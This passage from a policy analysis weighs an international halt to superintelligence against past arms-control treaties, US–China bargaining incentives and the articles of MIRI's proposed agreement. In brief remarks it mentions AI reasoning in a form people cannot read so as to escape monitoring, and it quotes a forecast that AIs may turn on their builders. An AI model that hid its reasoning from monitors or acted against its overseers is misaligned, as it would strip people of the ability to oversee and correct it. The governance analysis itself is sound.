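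Middle powers can do that preparation without either superpower. They can agree on common tests and incident reports, draft the rules of an international agency, and register the large clusters on their own territory. According to Libnanews, Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to advance international standards. A coalition that also included the main chip producers could slow both countries over several years, if its members accepted the retaliation. Neither the September statement nor the Paris Call limits training, so their signatories would have to make new commitments before either could become the basis of a halt.

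## How past moratoria became treaties

ControlAI and Aguirre both assume that domestic restraint can lead to a binding treaty. This has happened at least four times since 1958, taking two to nine years. These cases can show how restraint becomes a treaty, but because all four succeeded, they can't show how often the process fails. The table also includes two treaties that began without a moratorium and one negotiation that has not produced a treaty.

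| Agreement | National step | Time to a treaty | How members check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Soviet, American and British moratorium from late 1958 | Nearly 5 years | Each state's own monitoring | Testing moved underground |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | US renunciation, November 1969 | About 2½ years | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
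| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | US moratorium, October 1992 | 4 years | Sensors worldwide; inspections only once in force | Still not in force |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | US ban on most CFC sprays, 1978 | 9 years | Yearly reports on production and trade | Production of CFCs almost ended |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | None | 10 years from Ireland's first proposal | International inspections of states without nuclear weapons | Nearly every country joined, but four outside it now have the weapons |
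| New START, 2010 | None; it replaced a 1991 treaty | Not applicable | Mutual inspections and notifications | Expired in February 2026 |
| Autonomous weapons talks | None by the main military powers | No treaty after more than a decade | Undecided | Talks continue until 2028 |

### Two bans on nuclear tests

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons at the end of March 1958, which put pressure on the United States to do the same. People around the world were already worried about fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries rushed through more tests before the moratorium began that autumn.

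Their governments meant to use the pause to negotiate a complete ban. Scientists from both sides had already met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. But a small underground test looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. American negotiators at first wanted about 20 visits a year to Soviet territory, and Kennedy later considered accepting five. The Soviet government offered two or three, and later refused to allow any.

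After American underground tests in late 1958, Air Force analysts made the dispute worse by reporting that earthquakes would be much harder to tell from explosions than the Geneva scientists had thought. The analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that it took years for anyone to find the error. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Moscow feared that inspectors might expose its vastly exaggerated claims about how many nuclear weapons it could deliver. Governments may have similar worries about AI inspectors, and Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of the agreement they propose.

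The moratorium ended before the negotiators could agree on a treaty, and without one it had not protected any country from a rival preparing to resume testing. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and two months later set off the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks of the Soviet restart and atmospheric tests in April 1962. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests that year (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

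The Cuban missile crisis made the American and Soviet governments more willing to settle. In July 1963 their negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and finished a treaty in 10 days, because each side could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space without on-site inspections. Underground tests remained legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders (FCDO 1964, Article I). The American military chiefs accepted the treaty in return for a promise of aggressive underground testing. Fallout dropped sharply, but Kimball and Boese argue that this success also relieved the public pressure for a complete ban, which diplomats did not finish drafting for another 33 years.

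An AI treaty could go wrong in a similar way. If it banned only giant data centres, which are the easiest thing to see, developers could move to smaller training runs and research on algorithms. The public might then lose interest while the dangerous work continued.

The second test ban began with a nine-month moratorium that Congress imposed in October 1992, a year after the Soviet Union had stopped testing. President Clinton extended it. The United States had already carried out more than a thousand tests and could maintain its weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, so it gave up little by stopping. Diplomats finished the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The US Senate voted it down in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left nine of the 44 ratifications missing, including those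 of the United States and China.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, but its sensors already work and detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Members can't demand an inspection until the treaty is in force. The current US testing moratorium has lasted much longer than the one that began in 1958, though it depends on each president. In October 2025 Trump said the United States would resume testing, and his energy secretary then said this did not mean nuclear explosions. The proposed middle-power treaty on AI avoids the test ban's ratification problem because it doesn't depend on any particular country.

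### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, after a six-month review found that they gave the United States no compelling military advantage. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests instead that he wanted to imply that the weapons weren't worth having. Secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale, and American planners probably feared that poorer countries would build them as a cheap answer to the US nuclear arsenal. On either account, the United States could do without biological weapons because it had nuclear ones.

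Britain had already presented a draft treaty in July 1969, and Nixon endorsed its principles in his announcement. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told Congress that the Soviet Union and the United States deleted the ban on research and the on-site inspections from the British draft. Negotiators quickly agreed on the rest. The convention bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same vessel of bacteria can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

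At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. It came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some able to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving an order. Britain and the United States learned much more in October 1989, when the director of one laboratory defected. They pressed Moscow up to 15 times to close the programme, but Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and agreed to open the military laboratories, but the talks on access collapsed in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified.

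An American deception may have encouraged the Soviet biological weapons programme. Until mid-1971, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its own biological weapons work. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that this made no difference to their decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises the book he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, says the deception may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. The United States had stopped, but it had no agreed way to prove it. An American company that paused AI training would have the same problem, since a Chinese official could see that it had released nothing new but not what it was doing internally.

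### The Montreal Protocol

The agreement on the ozone layer took longest to reach and has worked best. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. European producers resisted going further. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the next year DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

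The first version of the Montreal Protocol would only have halved CFC production by the end of the century. But a two-thirds vote of members could tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered, without a new round of ratification, and members soon agreed to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere. Members report their production and trade each year and restrict trade with countries that stay out. From 1990, a fund paid for poorer countries to convert their factories. Every UN member eventually joined. The protocol also survived a serious violation. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

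The two-thirds vote resembles the yearly conference that Miotti wants for revising compute thresholds. But tightening the ozone limits became cheaper over time because chemical companies kept improving the replacements. By contrast, as algorithms improved, each reduction in a compute ceiling would forbid models that were more useful, so members would have a stronger reason to vote against it.

### Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and New START

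The AI plans copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than any other agreement. Its Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the IAEA, whose inspectors measure the uranium and plutonium at sites that each country declares. Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and inspectors discovered its extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997, 27 years after the treaty entered into force, states agreed on stronger rules that let inspectors visit undeclared places in countries that accept them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

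The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept inspections. An AI agreement couldn't make the same exception, because the countries most likely to build superintelligence would also have to sponsor the agreement. New START is a better comparison because, under that treaty, Russian and American inspectors visited each other's missile, bomber and submarine bases.

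New START took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapon movements, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) reports that Russia suspended its participation in inspections after it invaded Ukraine. The numerical limits lasted until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep them informally for a year, but Trump called New START badly negotiated and asked for a new treaty. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

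Trump wants China included in the next nuclear arms agreement. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and it insists that they make deep cuts first. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they pledged to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks but reached no concrete agreement on weapons. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) quotes Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, who thought the meeting could at best start a process. New START lasted 15 years, including an extension, and ControlAI wants its proposed AI prohibitions to last 20. A two-country agreement on AI would also have to account for any third country that became strong enough to matter.

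### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Countries have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols for different weapons. One protocol sets an encouraging precedent for a ban on superintelligence, because in 1995 members outlawed blinding lasers before armies used them widely. By contrast, Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that a review conference in December 2021 sent the subject of autonomous weapons back to experts.

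Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that before the next review conference, in November 2026, experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, though not on whether these would be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026) reports that Russia held up the formal sessions for most of the week by objecting to observers such as the European Union. Two EU diplomats said that the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules.

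The final text, agreed on 21 November, calls for the "elaboration" of an instrument, because some countries refused the word "negotiation". Experts are to report in 2028. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

None of the leading military powers had already stopped building autonomous weapons, so other countries had no existing restraint to write into law. The Pentagon's policy, which dates from 2012, requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but doesn't ban the weapons. Other countries could negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. They agreed a treaty in little more than a year, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland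 and the Baltic states have since left. A mine treaty can still save lives without the largest armies, but a superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the work it was meant to stop.

### Which conditions superintelligence shares

Violations were easy to detect in the most successful cases. Atmospheric tests spread debris across borders, and CFCs remain in the air for decades. The largest AI projects are also hard to hide, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 150 megawatts of electricity. But a cluster of 1,000, which could reach MIRI's ceiling on training compute in about a month, needs only about 1.5 megawatts, no more than a large hospital. Neither cluster emits anything that would let an outsider determine what it is computing. Frontier training is therefore partly like an atmospheric test, while small runs and research on algorithms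 are closer to the work of the Soviet biological weapons laboratories, where the equipment also had innocent uses.

The ozone agreement was easier because only a few companies produced CFCs. The supply of new advanced AI chips is even more concentrated, with about half a dozen companies controlling it, but a halt would still require finding the millions of chips already sold.

It is harder to judge whether superintelligence has adequate substitutes. Refrigerator makers could use other gases in place of CFCs, and the nuclear powers could use simulations in place of test explosions. The AI plans would permit tool AI and existing models, which could probably provide many of the medical and scientific benefits people hope for. But these systems would not satisfy a company that wants to automate most jobs or a government that wants a decisive advantage over its rivals.

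AI differs most from the earlier cases in the commercial losses a halt would cause. Nuclear tests and germ weapons had no open market, and CFCs were a small part of DuPont's sales. A halt to AI development would directly affect some of the world's most valuable companies. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that it would mean giving up beneficial abilities and the American lead.

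The military value of what governments gave up may matter more than any of these. The United States abandoned biological weapons after deciding that it didn't need them, and both test bans left nuclear arsenals in place. States that think autonomous weapons will win wars have refused to accept binding limits on them. Governments that expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance will probably refuse limits too, unless they come to believe that they couldn't control it.

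The earlier cases also took a discouragingly long time. Even the Biological Weapons Convention took about two and a half years from Nixon's announcement, and it was quick largely because it had no inspections. If research on algorithms continued for that long, the inspectors in MIRI's plan would have to look for single chips. A country that stopped first would therefore need to persuade others to restrict research on algorithms while the treaty was still being negotiated, but the Soviet Union and the United States removed a ban on research from the 1972 convention.

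## The bargain between the United States and China

The United States and the Soviet Union largely settled the terms of the Biological Weapons Convention before other countries signed it. A halt to superintelligence would need a similar understanding between the United States and China. The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but neither has offered to limit what its companies train.

### Why the plans depend on two governments

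The United States has most of the computing power, with almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, according to a June 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment. ECFR puts the two countries' combined share at around 90 per cent, which leaves China with roughly 15 per cent. Carnegie expects the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. But it considers the American lead fragile because electricity grids, permits and local opposition are holding back construction.

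China is also behind in chips. It relies on Huawei to design its domestic chips and on SMIC to manufacture them, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines. In June 2025 a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That would fill about two clusters of the size OpenAI probably used for GPT-6 Astra.

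The gap in models is much smaller, and the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months. Chinese developers may be close behind partly because they learn from American ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on Plan A, argues in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He now thinks Washington should regulate its own companies first and then invite Beijing to match it. This order is closer to Aguirre's than the one in the scenario is.

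Each plan eventually needs the cooperation of both governments, whatever its first step. Even the "hardwired" pause, which works through chip factories, would fail if China's SMIC kept making training chips after TSMC had stopped.

### Plan A's terms

Plan A describes the bargain in more detail than the other plans. While the two sides negotiate in 2029, nobody starts a new training run for about six months, a much shorter stop than the main pause in the mid-2030s. The governments then take joint control of new chips, with auditors from each side in the factories, and move existing chips to where both sides can see them. Plan A expects the governments to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Each country continues to regulate its own companies.

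The most unusual term is open research. *AI 2040 transparency plan* would have companies publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, but keep model weights, some of the training data and a few settings secret. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on unfinished models, with the same access as the companies' own staff.

Making every method public immediately should reduce the incentive to race. Suppose a company could make its AI more capable by letting it reason in a form that people can't read. Today it might do so because it fears a competitor will do it first. If the method immediately became public, the company would gain an advantage for only a few days, and its model would be harder to monitor.

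Open research would also help anyone running a covert project. The scenario estimates, very roughly, that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak. That would fall to about 47 per cent if researchers worked inside a guarded site and only reports approved by both governments came out, and to about 14 per cent if researchers and auditors had to live on the site and could send nothing out. The scenario still favours openness, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater worry than covert projects and that outside experts can't criticise a safety case they haven't seen.

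Chinese firms would catch up under these terms, and Kokotajlo wants them to. He told Rodriguez that neither a few companies nor one president should control all the best AI, and that slower, open research would let other companies and countries reach the frontier.

The governments would also make it possible to undo the progress if the deal collapsed. Otherwise the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. The scenario's solution, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, is to build China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the other side could easily seize them. Each country would destroy its own chips rather than lose them to its rival.

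| | Gains | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A view inside Chinese data centres; time to learn to control its own AI; less risk that one company or president gains unchecked power | Much of its lead; its companies' secret methods; sole control over chip exports; the safety of new data centres |
| China | A view inside American data centres; published American methods; time for its firms to catch up | Secrecy at sites with military uses; the freedom to publish its best models' weights; some of the Communist Party's control over industry; the safety of new data centres |

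The American losses are easier to measure. The sympathetic Planned Obsolescence post *Total research transparency would be nice* accepts that companies would lose valuable intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead. The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies to oppose the deal strongly because they would gain power without it.

Under a full halt like MIRI's, nobody would publish new methods because most of the research would stop. American companies would keep better models and more chips than their Chinese rivals, but they couldn't use them to build anything much more capable. China would gain less than under Plan A, but it would no longer have to fear that an American superintelligence could dominate it. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy and are not trying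 to achieve AGI. If he is right, a halt that keeps tool AI legal would hurt China less than it would hurt the American companies that have raised money on the promise of AGI, but China's leaders may not yet see much need for a halt.

### When cheating pays

The United States and China each need a reason to keep a deal as well as to sign it. A simple game with invented payoffs shows why that depends on detecting cheating. If both countries keep the halt, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. A country that cheats gets 5 if the other doesn't notice, but only 1 if inspectors catch it, because the deal then ends and both countries go back to racing.

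Cheating has a payoff of 5 if undetected and 1 if detected, so its average payoff is 5 − 4*p*, where *p* is the chance of detection. Keeping the deal has a payoff of 3, assuming the other side keeps it too. Keeping it is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, so *p* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half.

A larger prize raises that figure, because a cheat will accept a greater risk of getting caught.

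| Payoff for undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 75% |
| 21 | 90% |
| 101 | 98% |

A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance is near the bottom of the table, where no realistic inspection system would deter cheating. Governments can also change the other payoffs, for example by sharing the benefits of tool AI. If that raised the value of the halt from 3 to 4, a 25 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating for a prize of 5.

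The chance of detection also grows over time. If inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of finding a covert project each year, they would have a 49 per cent chance over three years and an 89 per cent chance over ten. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors missed would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If hidden work could succeed in three years, the chance of detection would be just short of the 50 per cent that the game requires.

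The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader of its blog objected that China would come out ahead anyway, because the deal would slow America whether or not the covert project succeeded. The game partly supports the reader. If a hidden project succeeds one time in ten, and its failures go unnoticed and the halt continues, cheating averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.2, slightly more than the 3 for honesty. But adding a 10 per cent chance that inspectors expose the project lowers the average to 2.98. So if covert projects rarely succeed, even weak inspections can deter them, provided the other side would end the deal over a violation.

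### Whether any terms suit both governments

The game gives both countries the same payoffs, but Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that terms good enough for one country would be unacceptable to the other. Better inspections can't solve this, because they only show whether a country is keeping terms it has already accepted.

The same kind of arithmetic shows where Friedman and the scenario differ. Suppose winning a race is worth 5, losing it is worth 0, and Washington thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 4, so Washington would refuse a halt worth 3. Now suppose some races end with nobody in control of the AI. If Washington considers that outcome as bad as losing to China, it should accept the halt once it thinks the chance of it is above 25 per cent. If it considers that outcome much worse, and scores it at −10, it should accept once the chance is above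 about 7 per cent. The AI Futures Project puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 30 per cent, so on its estimates the deal makes sense for Washington unless Washington considers defeat by China nearly as bad as extinction.

In reply to the argument about relative power, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident, but that he thinks AIs, under current conditions, are more likely than not to turn on the people who built them. He also argued that a president could not use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, but that superintelligence would help with that. He compares the cooperation he wants to that of the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff planned together constantly while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project.

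Friedman doubts that leaders will come to see AI this way. He criticizes the scenario for treating disagreement as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI of their own to a stronger shared system that exposed their research and limited their armed forces. Some Americans reason similarly. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* quotes the Trump administration's AI action plan, which calls denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries a matter of national security. Trump's later decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China suggests that the policy is negotiable.

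A shift in the balance of power could also change which side wants a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China expects to fall behind, since it leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and electricity generation. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more, because the side falling behind always gains most from stopping. On this view, the best time for a deal may be when neither side is confident of winning. That period could be brief, so the governments would need to have terms ready beforehand.

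Friedman also thinks Plan A requires abilities that neither state has. Beijing can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but it is bad at independent audits and at telling outsiders the truth about military sites. Washington has strong courts and technical experts, but private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. He says the scenario gives each country the other's strengths. He also criticises its treatment of other countries, since Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would all bargain for something in return for cooperating, and Canada and Mongolia might not want to host another country's hostages. Data centres that a rival could easily seize might also tempt someone to strike first in a crisis.

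Friedman notes that the scenario's own forecasts gave the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and found a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. In the interview, the estimate for Plan A or something like it was 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo also cited a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan, but he considers every alternative worse.

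*Is it Actually a Deal?* also points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. If they had failed, the main remedy left would have been to destroy the data centres. Governments would be reluctant to put their economies at such risk without knowing how they would handle an ordinary disagreement. Under nuclear deterrence, radar can give clear warning of missiles, but experts might argue for months about whether a training method was dangerous. A co-author of Plan A replied that a loose arrangement would still be better than the present situation, and that he would welcome a better procedure.

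Friedman proposes starting with much less. The two governments could notify each other of large training runs, open some civilian clusters to visitors and jointly test models for a few catastrophic abilities. Washington could relax some export controls in return. Each concession would be reversible and each agreement would include a withdrawal period. The proposal resembles the early stages of MIRI's scenario. It would be easier to sign than Plan A, but it would leave both countries free to build superintelligence while they gained confidence in each other.

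### Enforcing a halt inside China

If both presidents signed, their governments would still have to make companies comply. A 2025 review of *A Narrow Path* looked at how ControlAI's rules would work in China and found four weak points.

ControlAI's plan relies on regulators who can act independently of politicians. The reviewer argues that in China, ministries, local governments and favoured companies can all pressure a regulator, who might then overlook one incomplete report on a training run and then another, until a company was close to superintelligence. The reviewer would drop the independence requirement and instead demand technical competence and outside checks. China already regulates its civil nuclear industry this way. The regulators answer to Party-led ministries, but IAEA inspectors also visit under a treaty.

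Local officials in China are another problem, because they win promotion for economic growth and value a successful AI company. When Beijing set targets for cleaner air in 2013, officials in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors. This changed only when the central government sent in its own inspectors. The reviewer recommends central inspection for AI, along with foreign training and equipment that would let the international agency see what local officials were doing. The United States has a similar problem, because its states compete for data centres.

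Companies could also look for loopholes. The reviewer imagines a laboratory training several smaller models, each below the compute threshold, on unregistered chips and then combining them. Nobody has shown that this would produce a frontier model, and Aguirre's rule that companies count all the compute behind a finished model would forbid it. A stronger point is that a model can do much better by using more computing power on each answer, which a limit on training doesn't count. The reviewer suggests recording copies of the weights during training and building security features into chips. Party committees, which already operate inside Chinese technology firms, could enforce the rules if the leadership told them to.

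The hardest problem to fix is that China's interests may change. While it depends on foreign chips, it has a strong reason to comply. Once SMIC can make enough advanced chips, trade penalties will matter less and a secret project will be easier to supply. The reviewer faults *A Narrow Path* for leaving this until Phase 1 and wants the treaty to include incentives from the start, such as sanctions for countries that break the rules. Members would get benefits such as access to chips, senior roles in joint research and a share of the wealth from any safe AGI. In the game, these benefits make the deal more valuable to keep, but a self-sufficient China would also expect to gain more from cheating. The reviewer adds that the United States and its AI companies may currently be the bigger obstacle, and that foreigners who assume China will cheat may make an agreement impossible.

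### What the two governments have said

In November 2023 the two governments recognised the need for formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results modest. The most important was a pledge by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*).

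Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. On 25 September the United States announced a new dialogue on AI and a safety channel. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence in general. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The American name could mislead readers of the plans, since the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI that already exists. An agreement to discuss "super intelligence" in this sense does not address whether to stop anyone from building AI smarter than people.

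The presidents met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting despite new friction over American restrictions on advanced chips. Trump told Xi that their countries would have no trouble while the two of them were in power. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, thought progress would be easier on farm trade than on AI or chips.

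Trump told the APEC summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also ruled out international limits, saying "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports both remarks). An agreement with China alone might not count as globalist regulation, but a halt would certainly control AI, which he also opposed.

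Xi sounded more willing. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he wanted the two governments to deal with AI's security risks and keep people in control of it. But he also wants AI to spread. In July he said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia and India. Plan A would stop countries from publishing the weights of the best models, so Beijing would have to withdraw part of what it is offering poorer countries.

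The most specific result came a day later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons, but not as far as MIRI's opening stage, which includes a promise about cyberattacks. It would also be hard to check, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation or simply approved it.

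Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The trade truce between their countries runs until 10 January 2027.

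## Treaty institutions and the single international laboratory

If the United States and China agreed on a halt, they would need institutions to employ inspectors and adjust the limits as the technology changed. MIRI's proposed agreement would leave final decisions to the two governments and give the daily work to a technical agency. *A Narrow Path* would add a court and a joint laboratory, while Plan A would rely mostly on each country's own regulators and on auditors from the other country.

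### The fifteen articles of the MIRI agreement

In Article I of the agreement by Scher and colleagues, each member promises not to build superintelligence, to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so, and not to obstruct reasonable efforts to stop non-members. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that, any development beyond the agreement's limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence unless the coalition's technical body has authorised it. Showing that a secret training run was meant only to produce a better translation program would not be a defence.

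Article IV caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP for new models and 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing ones. Between 50 and 100 models were above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, many of them with public weights. Governments can't stop people from using models whose weights are public, but the cap on further training limits how much anyone can change them. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code, give officials supervised access to its data and use only methods on an approved list. It also needs written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. A Brazilian university training a modest language model would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments. The technical body can make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the cap.

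Articles V to VII cover hardware. Members have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, although the timetable in the appendix allows up to two years for the smallest clusters. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely, but governments must give 14 days' notice before anyone moves them. Chip factories may operate only under monitoring. Members can normally buy AI chips from one another, but both the United States and China must approve sales of chipmaking machines, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. If inspectors can't establish what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off. Military and intelligence data centres could get less intrusive checks, which Scher and colleagues concede might look unfair.

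Articles VIII and IX restrict research on topics that include more efficient training methods, training spread over many sites, and the design of better AI chips. Officials would decide which of this work may continue under monitoring and which is banned. Nvidia, for example, could go on selling its current chips but might never be allowed to improve them. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Each member country would send a representative to the division that makes these decisions, the only part of the technical body in which every country has a guaranteed seat.

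Articles X to XII deal with suspected cheating. Members protect whistleblowers, offer them asylum, and can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours but need not accept more than 20 visits a year. A state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. After confirming a breach, the two leading governments can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend the forcible measures that Article XII permits as a last resort.

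Under Article XIII, the technical body tests models trained within the limits to see whether the limits still work. Article XIV lets the United States and China amend the agreement by consensus. Other members can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration and sets the terms for leaving it.

### A council of two

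According to MIRI, the Executive Council created by Article III may never grow beyond the United States and China. Both must agree to every positive decision, and each can veto any decision by the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which tracks chips, checks their use and classifies research. The Council appoints the CTB's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and Council members pay the regular budget. The Council may invite other countries to join its discussions.

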